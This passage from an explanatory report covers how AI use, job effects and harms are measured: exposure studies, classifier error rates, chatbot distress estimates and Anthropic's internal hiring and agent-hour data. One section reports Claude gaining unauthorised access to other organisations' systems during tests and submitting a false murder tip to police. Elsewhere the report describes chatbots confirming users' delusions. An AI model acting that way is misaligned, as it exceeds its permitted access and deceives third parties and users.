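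This result rules out a large effect. If unemployment among the most exposed workers had doubled from 3% to 6%, as US unemployment doubled in the 2007–2009 recession, the comparison would have shown it. Anthropic estimated that it could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller one. The comparison would also miss any effect that raised unemployment equally in both groups.

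Among people aged 22 to 25, the share starting a job in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2% a month, while the share starting one in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Since ChatGPT's release, their hiring into exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 rate. This drop is only just statistically significant, and Anthropic found no such drop for workers over 25. Slower hiring need not raise unemployment, because young people who don't find a first job may stay in education or stop looking, and the survey often has no occupation on record for them.

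Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already found something similar in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from the payroll company ADP. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6–16%, mostly because of slower hiring. Payroll records don't depend on people answering a survey correctly, so the agreement makes it more likely that the slowdown is real. The agreement is weaker evidence that AI caused the slowdown, since the business cycle and trade policy also affect some occupations more than others.

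For the June report, Anthropic asked Claude users what they expected, and linked about 9,700 sets of answers to the respondents' usage. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, slightly below the rate at which Americans normally lose jobs. They were more worried about junior colleagues, and over a third put the chance that one would lose their job above 60%. People who handed Claude whole tasks most often were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects. Enthusiasm might explain both the delegation and the optimism, although the pattern held when Anthropic accounted for how long people had been using Claude. The sample doesn't represent the workforce, since women made up 12% of it and about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers.

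### What workers report about their own tasks

The accuracy of observed exposure depends on how well conversations are matched to occupations, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, give good reasons to doubt that match. They run a nationally representative online survey of US workers. In four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, they recorded each respondent's occupation and looked up its ten most important work activities in O*NET. Respondents selected the activities they regularly performed, then said which of those they had used generative AI for. The survey therefore measures each task's adoption rate, which is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it.

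Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with task-level data from the 2025 studies of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4, where 1 would mean a perfect match in the relative importance of tasks. The companies' data differ from one another as well as from the survey. Differences in customers probably explain some of this, but the researchers attribute much of it to classification.

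When a lawyer pastes a contract into ChatGPT and asks for clearer wording, the work falls under drafting legal documents in O*NET. But the conversation usually doesn't show that the user is a lawyer, so the classifier labels it as editing written materials. It put more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in that category, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists the task. Those workers would have to use ChatGPT extraordinarily heavily for both figures to be right. Gathering information and designing computer systems are similar catch-all categories. As a result, the ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the companies' data but only 22% in the survey.

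Much of the concentration OpenAI found in the ten most common activities may therefore come from the classifier. The decline from 56.0% to 51.1% could still reflect a real change, provided the classifier made the same kinds of mistakes throughout the seven quarters.

Bick and colleagues count Anthropic's measure of observed exposure among those likely to be inaccurate. It is less vulnerable than a simple count, because a task only has to reach a minimum, and conversations beyond that make no difference. But if Claude classifies the lawyers' conversations as editing, the lawyers' own task may never reach the minimum. Errors like this can hide effects on jobs. Suppose that AI has raised unemployment among exposed workers by one percentage point, and that a quarter of the workers in each group belong in the other. Measured unemployment would rise by 0.75 points in the "exposed" group and 0.25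 points in the "unexposed" group. Anthropic's comparison would probably miss that half-point difference. The error rate is probably lower than a quarter when comparing programmers with cooks, but a lower rate would still make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

Similar doubts apply to Microsoft's results. Tomlinson and colleagues found that people most often wanted Copilot's help with gathering information and writing, while Copilot mostly provided information, wrote, taught and advised. They scored each occupation by combining these activities with how well the AI did them. Computer and mathematical jobs, office and administrative support, and sales scored high. Bick and colleagues also found high adoption in computer-related occupations, but clerical and administrative workers used AI less than standard predictions of exposure would suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules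 or limited technical skills. Classifying a conversation as drafting a routine letter doesn't reveal whether the user was a clerk or a manager. Microsoft's conversations also date from 2024, so they provide a baseline but don't show what has changed since.

The survey has weaknesses too. People may forget using AI or prefer not to admit it, and someone who used it once for a task counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The survey also isn't completely separate from the labs, since David Deming, one of its four authors, is also an author of *How People Use ChatGPT* and OpenAI Signals. None of the funders the paper lists is an AI company.

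The survey's largest gap is probably work outside a person's usual role, because respondents see only the main activities of their own occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a report for OpenAI, examined such work by classifying messages according to whether the task belonged to the user's own occupation, to another one, or to none in particular, as with summarising or scheduling. Tasks from other occupations made up 43.5% of the occupation-specific messages but only 16.8% of all work messages, which implies that about 61% of work messages were too generic to assign to any occupation. This supports the view that chat logs reveal basic activities better than jobs. The outside evidence on basic activities agrees with the labs' data, since earlier waves of the survey and the 2025 ChatGPT study both found that writing was the most common use.

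OpenAI presents the 43.5% as a sign that AI is broadening people's roles. It may be, but owners of small firms did their own marketing long before ChatGPT, and there is no figure from an earlier period to compare it with. OpenAI's September follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), found that some of these tasks become a regular part of how people use AI. That makes them less likely to be one-off experiments, but people may have already been doing them before they used ChatGPT.

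### Conversations collected without the companies

Donated chat histories let researchers read the conversations behind a category and ask the donors who they are. *Bowling with ChatGPT* used histories that people had requested under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and then donated. The most common topics were health, at 10.1%, and finance, at 9.4%. OpenAI's main topics don't include either, so in Signals such questions would be spread across "practical guidance" and "seeking information".

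The donors were heavy users by design. Each needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and only 837 of the 2.6 million users in the public dataset WildChat met those conditions. Half of the donors lived in the United States, even though the law is European. The researchers do not share the histories and will delete them within three years of finishing the project, which protects the donors but prevents anyone else from rechecking the results.

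ChatGPT often ends a reply by suggesting a next step. The study also found that the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period of the data. Some of the growth in messages may therefore come from these suggestions rather than from people bringing more tasks to ChatGPT.

Most donation studies have covered Europe and the United States. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use accounted for 55–64% of conversations in each country. Coursework was about as common as work, so work made up roughly a fifth of conversations, compared with 32.2% of messages in OpenAI's worldwide data. The low figure may be due more to who donated than to which countries they live in. The donors came from Clickworker, a website for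 small paid online tasks, and many were students, so they were less likely than adults in general to have salaried office jobs. The researchers also counted conversations, while OpenAI counts messages, which would lower work's share if work conversations run longer than others.

Even so, the study supports OpenAI's broad finding that most ChatGPT use is not for work. This support is not fully independent, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used classifiers designed by OpenAI and Anthropic, though they first checked them against human labels. To find topics that the classifiers' categories might obscure, they also used an algorithm to group each country's conversations by topic. The groups included translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and health in India and Brazil. OpenAI's scheme can class questions about both symptoms and religious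 practice as practical guidance.

They found no growth in the share of conversations in which people handed ChatGPT a task. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rapid growth of agents, because the donated histories contain only ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic found that delegation in the same period grew mostly in separate products.

The main advantage of the AI Observatory's pooled conversations is that they cover 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, so researchers can compare products in a way that no single company's data allows. But the 24,521 conversations average about 470 per model, too few to show much about the less common uses of any one model. The original studies also recruited people in different ways, so an apparent difference between two models may be a difference between two groups of volunteers. The conversations end in 2025, before much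 of the shift to agents.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that the analyses labs publish often answer the labs' own questions. For now, the outside sources are most useful for finding mistakes and omissions in the labs' categories. None is large or representative enough to replace the labs' estimates of how common each use is.

### Why use does not measure output or jobs

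Even a perfect count of AI use would not show AI's economic effects. A law firm might have ten paralegals who each spend two hours of an eight-hour day on letters. If AI halves that time, the firm saves ten hours a day, the equivalent of 1.25 jobs. It could then cut a job, take on more clients, or have the paralegals spend longer on each case. At first, the usage data would look the same whichever it chose.

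It is also hard to tell from usage data how much people gain from AI. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions in Anthropic's November 2026 study of research use, somewhat more than the estimated 27.6% of researchers' time that it takes up, EconoTimes reported. The comparison doesn't show whether researchers finish sooner with Claude, or whether checking the results takes up the time they save. In Anthropic's June survey, 86% of respondents said AI had made them faster and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work, but they were regular Claude users judging themselves.

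Anthropic has also looked at how much computing conversations use as a possible sign of value. Conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use a twentieth as many tokens. The wages are also those of the occupation that normally does the task, and the person asking may have a different job.

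The same report notes that in conversations about better-paid work, Claude produces more and the user also contributes more. Anthropic considers this closer to AI complementing workers than replacing them. That is a fair description of the conversations, but it doesn't show how employment will change. A company whose marketing managers stay closely involved and get twice as much done may still decide it needs fewer of them.

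The person who loses work to AI may not use it. In the June survey, 27% of respondents said that AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. When a café owner designs a menu with Claude instead of paying a designer, the usage data include a design task and a satisfied user, but not the designer's lost income.

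## Estimating how often use goes wrong

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells the story of the death of a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Families, journalists and lawyers can make such cases public, but a hundred cases among ten million users would be a rate 100 times higher than a hundred among a billion. Calculating the rate requires counting all the similar conversations and dividing by the total, and only the company that runs the chatbot has the records to do that. Even the company can only estimate the rate, because it relies on a model to find a small number of serious conversations among millions of ordinary ones.

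### Published estimates of distress and dependence

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The table gives the estimated rates.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
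| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (broader definition) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people, as Platformer calculated, and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These figures describe the users' condition, not how ChatGPT responded to them. Someone who mentions a suicide plan counts the same whether ChatGPT directs them to a crisis line or encourages them. OpenAI said an update had reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but it didn't publish the rate itself. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

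OpenAI did publish test scores for more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated model met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built tests like these around cases its models were already getting wrong, so the 9% error rate doesn't represent how often people in crisis get a bad response in ordinary use.

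*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts between December 12 and 19, 2025. The researchers used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to look for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, or in which someone left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

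About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The rates of severe potential to distort moral judgements and decisions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. In about one conversation in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for example because they were in an acute crisis.

The researchers measured potential because a single conversation rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since many people with such regrets never come back to tell Claude.

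OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania and Anthropic's 0.076% for severe distortion measure different things, although the figures are close. OpenAI counted people whose messages suggested illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, whether or not the user was ill.

Neither study measures misuse. Sharma and colleagues left out conversations in which the user had malicious aims, because they don't think Claude should help such people get what they want. Misuse is also harder to count than distress, since people who know they are breaking the rules have a reason to disguise it. The number of accounts a company bans is a poor substitute for the rate of misuse, because it rises both when misuse grows and when the company looks harder for it.

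### When false alarms outnumber real cases

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The rate a company observes depends on both:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve a crisis, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In a million conversations, it flags 900 of the 1,000 real cases. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000 conversations. The observed rate is therefore about 0.19%, nearly double the true rate, and fewer than half of the flagged conversations involve a crisis. With 99% specificity, which would be excellent for most purposes, the observed rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

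OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote to its estimates, comparing its system to a medical test for a rare disease. The company accepts some false alarms because a stricter system would miss more real cases.

A company that knew its classifier's error rates could correct for them:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity − (1 − specificity))

In practice, the company needs to know the specificity very precisely. If it believes the specificity is 99.9% when it is really 99.85%, the formula gives a corrected rate of about 0.16% when the true rate is 0.1%. To tell those two specificities apart, the company would have to check many thousands of ordinary conversations, because checking 1,000 would produce one or two false alarms either way.

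The published rates put an upper limit on false alarms. OpenAI's system flagged 0.01% of messages for psychosis or mania, so it wrongly flags at most about one ordinary message in 10,000. Even at that low rate, most of the flagged messages could still be false alarms.

Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is weak evidence that the severe rate is accurate, because a moderate conversation rated as severe still passes the check. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, and the classifier rated 5% of them as severe, the severe count would be 50% too high. The first stage also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. The researchers gave a range of 0.045% to 0.052% for the rate of distorted beliefs that users had adopted, but this range accounts only for sampling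 error, not for the classifier's mistakes. They warn against treating any of their rates as precise.

Human reviewers can remove the false alarms without reading every conversation. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the classifier in the example would flag about 190, and reviewers who read those would find 90 real cases. The ten cases it missed are much harder to find, because they are scattered among the nearly 100,000 conversations it did not flag. A reviewer would have to read about 10,000 of those to find one.

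Missed cases matter even more when a company uses a classifier to get help to someone. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered it alongside a report that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had not worked as intended. A count of the alerts parents received wouldn't reveal this kind of failure, because it leaves out the alerts they should have received.

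### Messages, conversations and people

Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a week, with ten messages in each. One person mentions a suicide plan in five messages of a single conversation. That is 0.1% of users, 0.01% of conversations or 0.005% of messages. A company that wanted to look safe could truthfully report the per-message rate.

Heavy users can instead make the rate per conversation higher than the rate per user. If the same person had 200 conversations that week and mentioned the plan in all of them, the rate would be about 2% of conversations but still 0.1% of users. In the first release of the public dataset WildChat, more than a third of the English conversations involved generating fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* shows that a small number of heavy users dominated this activity, and that some of them asked for variations on the same story for months. The share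 of users who generated fiction was therefore probably much lower than a third.

OpenAI published rates for both users and messages, which is more useful than either alone. For suicide, however, the user rate counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Readers therefore can't combine the two to work out how many such messages the average person at risk sends.

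The share of users affected also depends on the length of the period. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly figure is also 0.15% if they are the same people every week. If they are different people each week, it is 7.8%, assuming that the same users are active all year. OpenAI's weekly figure doesn't show which is closer to the truth, but a company could find out by following accounts over time.

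Some problems are hard to see in a single message. In most of the groups of conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined for false beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. A user might begin with a suspicion about a colleague and end up, many messages later, with an elaborate conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed at every step, even though each reply might look only slightly too agreeable. The researchers examined whole conversations but couldn't link one person's conversations together, so they would have missed a belief that developed over weeks of separate chats.

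### Why a single estimate can't show a trend or a cause

OpenAI warned that its future figures may not be comparable with those from October 2025, because it keeps revising its definitions and tools. Even a small improvement in a classifier can make a problem look less common. If the specificity in the example rose from 99.9% to 99.95%, the observed rate would fall from 0.19% to 0.14% without any change in what people said. False alarms can also make a real increase look smaller. If the true rate doubled to 0.2% while specificity stayed at 99.9%, the observed rate would rise by only about half, to 0.28%.

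Sharma and colleagues tried to measure a trend by applying the same classifier to older conversations. Anthropic keeps conversations for longer if users have rated them with a thumbs up or down, so they used more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

The rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models may have contributed. But it continued gradually over several months, whereas a change in the model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of rated conversations may have changed too. As models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have had a reason to complain about them, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share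 of those rated. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

They did rule out that the increase came only from people talking to Claude about riskier subjects. In the December sample, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. If relationships and lifestyle grew from 5% to 20% of conversations, and the rates stayed at 8% for that subject and 1% for everything else, the overall rate would rise from 1.35% to 2.4% even if Claude's behavior didn't change. In the older data, high-risk subjects did become more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects.

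Such a shift would also distort a comparison between two companies. Software development made up about 40% of Claude conversations, which would make Claude's overall rate look better than that of a chatbot people mostly use for personal advice. Comparing one product with its own past has the same problem. OpenAI reported in June 2026, for example, that ChatGPT's user base had become more global and diverse.

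Even a reliable trend wouldn't establish that a chatbot was causing distress. People in crisis may turn to ChatGPT because they are in crisis, and some might be worse off without it. Researchers can test for an effect by randomly assigning people to different kinds of chatbot use and comparing them afterwards. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a controlled trial of this kind, which the company ran with the MIT Media Lab alongside an analysis of real use. But a crisis that affects one user in a thousand will hardly appear in a trial of ordinary size.

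User complaints wouldn't fill the gap. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. The same was true when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were clearly worse only when people had acted against their values, for example by sending a text message, and these people often said they regretted it. A company that relied on complaints would therefore rarely hear from someone whom Claude had convinced of something false, such as that the neighbours were spying on them.

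### The case for regular harm reports

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI companies publish regular transparency reports on harm, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, the company would explain how it defines and detects it and report how often it occurred. The company would also describe its safeguards, how it enforces its rules, and how well both work.

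The proposal covers misuse that harms other people, mistaken reliance on a chatbot's advice, and harmful content that nobody asked for, such as a false accusation against a real person. OpenAI's and Anthropic's estimates leave out much of this, including how often people get wrong answers to medical, legal or financial questions. Far more people may face that problem than a mental health crisis. A model can pick out the legal questions, but someone with legal knowledge has to judge the answers.

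Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to object to the cost, and reply that they need to examine only a small sample to estimate a rate. This makes producing a harm report much easier than protecting every user. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. For a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% if the reviewers made no mistakes. Rarer harms need larger samples.

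Different products also need different definitions. Strong emotional attachment might be a warning sign in a homework helper and the main selling point of a companion app. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Tanjaya and Pratt for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, puts the lack of common standards first among the obstacles to this kind of reporting and recommends that companies, researchers and civil society groups agree on shared norms. Sharma and colleagues have made a start by publishing their definitions and instructions so that other companies can run the same analysis. Publishing rates for each subject would also help, because otherwise a company with many programmers among its customers could look safer than it is.

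Definitions also need to stay the same from one report to the next. When a company improves one, it can apply both the old and new versions to the same conversations for a while, so that readers can see how much of any change in the results comes from the new definition. It has to do this when it changes the definition, because it may later delete the older conversations.

A further objection is that detailed reports could help people misuse the models. This concern contributed to Anthropic's decision to withhold categories about misuse from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. Knowing that 0.02% of conversations involve attempted fraud wouldn't help a fraudster much, but knowing which kinds of request most often get past the filters would. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to assess their safeguards publicly, which could reveal such weaknesses, though a company could publish an overall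 success rate without listing the failures.

Companies might also fear for their reputations. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the public needs the reports to judge how well companies prevent harm. But a company that gets better at detecting harm will publish higher rates, and may look worse than a competitor that makes little effort to detect it. If the classifier in the earlier example caught only 45% of real cases instead of 90%, the observed rate would fall from 0.19% to 0.14%. Reports would therefore need to include the detection method and its error rates to allow fair comparisons between companies.

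### Incidents that Anthropic found late in its own records

A company can also overlook serious events that are already in its records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR.

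Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't establish how often such incidents happen. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second figure is much lower mainly because Anthropic added a huge number of transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible.

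On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, less serious actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can do little to check that judgement.

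In one case, the organisation identified itself. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test that had it make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

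Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, so a legal reporting deadline that started at discovery would have applied only to those nine days. The police had the tip in their records throughout. Their system had marked it as spam, and they did not learn that an AI had sent it until Anthropic told them, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

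## How work is changing inside an AI lab

An AI lab can study its own staff in more detail than it can study its customers, because it has its employees' job titles, calendars and hiring records as well as their sessions with AI. Anthropic has published two such studies. The first, from December 2025, relied mostly on what engineers said about their own work. The second, from October 2026, used company records and found that AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees, and that juniors made up a shrinking share of technical hires. Anthropic suggests that other employers could see the same changes.

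### What engineers said in 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. In August 2025, respondents estimated on average that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

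More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They mostly handed over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept the design decisions for themselves. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Some of this was "nice-to-have", such as interactive dashboards, so a 50% increase in output probably added less than 50% in value. Suppose an engineer who used to finish 100 tasks now finishes 150, and uses Claude for 59% of them. About 24 of those tasks would not have been done without Claude, which is nearly half of the gain.

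Like the survey, the transcripts indicate that people were delegating more. Claude's longest run of actions without human input averaged 9.8 actions per transcript in February 2025 and 21.2 in August. The transcripts don't show how much faster anyone worked, and the survey is weak evidence on that. Respondents were not anonymous to their employer and had to remember their habits from a year before. About half had answered an open invitation, which may have attracted enthusiasts. Anthropic cited research by METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up, and concluded that its own findings "likely don't generalize" to other organisations for now.

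### A smaller share of junior hires

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) relies much less on people's memory. It combines staffing records, agent telemetry, measures of output, calendars and interviewers' scorecards with 17 interviews. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by mid-2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

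As with work messages on ChatGPT, the number can hold steady or grow while the share falls. If a company makes 100 technical hires in one year and 27 are juniors, the number of juniors at a 9% share depends on how much hiring has grown:

| | First year | Hiring doubles | Hiring triples | Hiring quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Junior share | 27% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
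| Junior hires | 27 | 18 | 27 | 36 |

Anthropic's workforce tripled in a year and its technical hiring kept growing, according to the passages quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The number of juniors on its technical staff has probably risen, even though their share of that staff fell from 21% to 14%. Technical departments went from 61% to 56% of the workforce. For every 1,000 employees at the start, there would have been about 128 junior technical staff (21% of 610), rising to about 235 (14% of 1,680) after the workforce tripled. The periods behind these percentages don't match exactly, but the junior share would have had to fall much further for the number to drop.

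Young applicants have still missed out on jobs. If juniors had kept their 27% share while hiring tripled, the company in the table would have hired 81 of them instead of 27. It is harder to say how much of that difference is due to AI. In April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. A majority said AI had led them to look for different skills, which could reduce the junior share even among managers who hired as many people as before.

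The junior share of non-technical hires and staff barely changed, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report. This makes it less likely that Anthropic simply became choosier about everyone as it grew. But a richer and better-known company may also find it easier to attract experienced engineers, whatever AI can do. People inside the company began talking about needing fewer junior technical staff in January 2026, so any earlier decline probably had other causes.

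The scorecards suggest what the company wanted instead. Wilmers and colleagues used a classifier to count the skills that interviewers mentioned in several thousand scorecards. Interviewers of technical candidates increasingly mentioned autonomy and judgement, and mentioned expertise in a particular field less. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical jobs and from about 7% to 28% for others. These counts of what interviewers wrote don't show whether the people hired for their judgement turned out to have better judgement.

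### Why an agent hour is not an hour of human work

By August 2026, agents that employees directed themselves worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research teams, the ratio was 19 to 1. Park explains that the count includes the time an agent spends generating text and using tools, but excludes waits of more than 30 minutes. It also adds the hours of subagents, which an agent starts to work on parts of a task. The researchers calculated employees' hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

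At six to one, the average employee's agents run for a total of 240 hours a week, which is possible in a 168-hour week because many run at once. If an engineer asks an agent to find a bug, and it starts four subagents that each search a different part of the code for an hour, that adds four agent hours, even if three of the subagents find nothing. An experienced engineer might have found the bug in 20 minutes, or never found it.

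The measure can also fall when agents get faster. If a new model finishes the same search in a quarter of the time, the four subagents log one hour in total instead of four, and they appear to have done less work. A rising ratio is good evidence that people are running more agents for longer, but it doesn't mean that the agents do six times as much work as the staff, or that Anthropic would need six times as many people without them.

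### Following the same engineers over time

Anthropic's engineers made about five times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) per person as in December 2025. But the models improved and the company grew quickly over those months, so this increase isn't an estimate of what agents added.

To get closer to one, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started using coding agents with 74 who had not yet done so. They counted someone as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The method, called two-way fixed effects, treats each person's monthly output as a sum:

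output = the person's usual level + the company-wide level that month + the effect of agents, if the person has adopted them

Suppose an engineer makes 20 commits a month before adopting agents and 50 afterwards, while a colleague without agents goes from 30 to 40. The colleague's gain suggests that 10 of the adopter's 30 extra commits would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of agents is 20 commits a month. Comparing the two engineers only at the end would give an estimate of 10, because it ignores that the adopter started 10 commits behind.

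Output rose markedly after engineers adopted agents. The design rules out that adopters had always been more productive, or that everyone's output was rising. It can't rule out that something else changed for the adopters at the same time and raised their output. For example, an engineer who moves to a new product might start using agents because there is a lot of code to write, and would have written more that month even without them. The report includes the caveat that "tool adoption is not random".

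The comparison group can bias the estimate too. If engineers without agents spend more of their day reviewing the code that their colleagues' agents produce, their own output falls and the agents look more effective than they are. The agents can also look less effective than they are, because the standard version of the method partly compares late adopters with earlier ones. If agents keep improving, the early adopters' output keeps rising, and the method counts some of that rise as a company-wide trend.

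### More code is not more value

Even a perfect estimate of the effect on commits would not show how valuable those commits were. An engineer can split the same work into more commits, and some of the extra code may be for features nobody needs. Wilmers and colleagues make a similar point in the report, and they also tested whether the agents' code was worse. They compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had committed in the same month and directory. Engineers deleted or reversed both kinds about equally often within 90 days.

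That is some evidence that agents aren't filling the codebase with bad code. However, engineers choose what to delegate, and in 2025 they said they mostly gave Claude work that was easy to check. If agents still get the easier code, they should have fewer failures than people, so an equal rate would be a slightly bad sign. Code can also survive for 90 days because nobody has looked at it.

Microsoft has released a comparable study of its own engineers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of them as they gained access to Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, a similar tool from a Microsoft subsidiary. Adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging it.

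The 24% and the fivefold increase are not directly comparable. Savelieva estimated how much the tools added over four months, whereas the fivefold increase reflects everything that changed at Anthropic since December. One pull request can also contain many commits. A closer comparison is the 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer that Anthropic reported when its engineers took up Claude Code in 2025, although that is also a simple before-and-after figure.

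Outside the AI companies, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that had adopted coding tools at different times. Both AI assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully show up in the software the firms produced or the number of people they employed. Code review held back much of the gain from agents. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. A company could therefore make many more commits while its customers noticed little difference.

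Anthropic's other measures of output have similar limits. Its salespeople each closed more deals and its lawyers processed more contracts, but demand for Claude was also growing fast, and salespeople can close more deals without working any better when their product is popular. The report also puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at two to four times that of Google and Meta at the same age, after adjusting for inflation. That comparison leaves out the computing Anthropic has to buy to earn its revenue.

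### Human attention as the bottleneck

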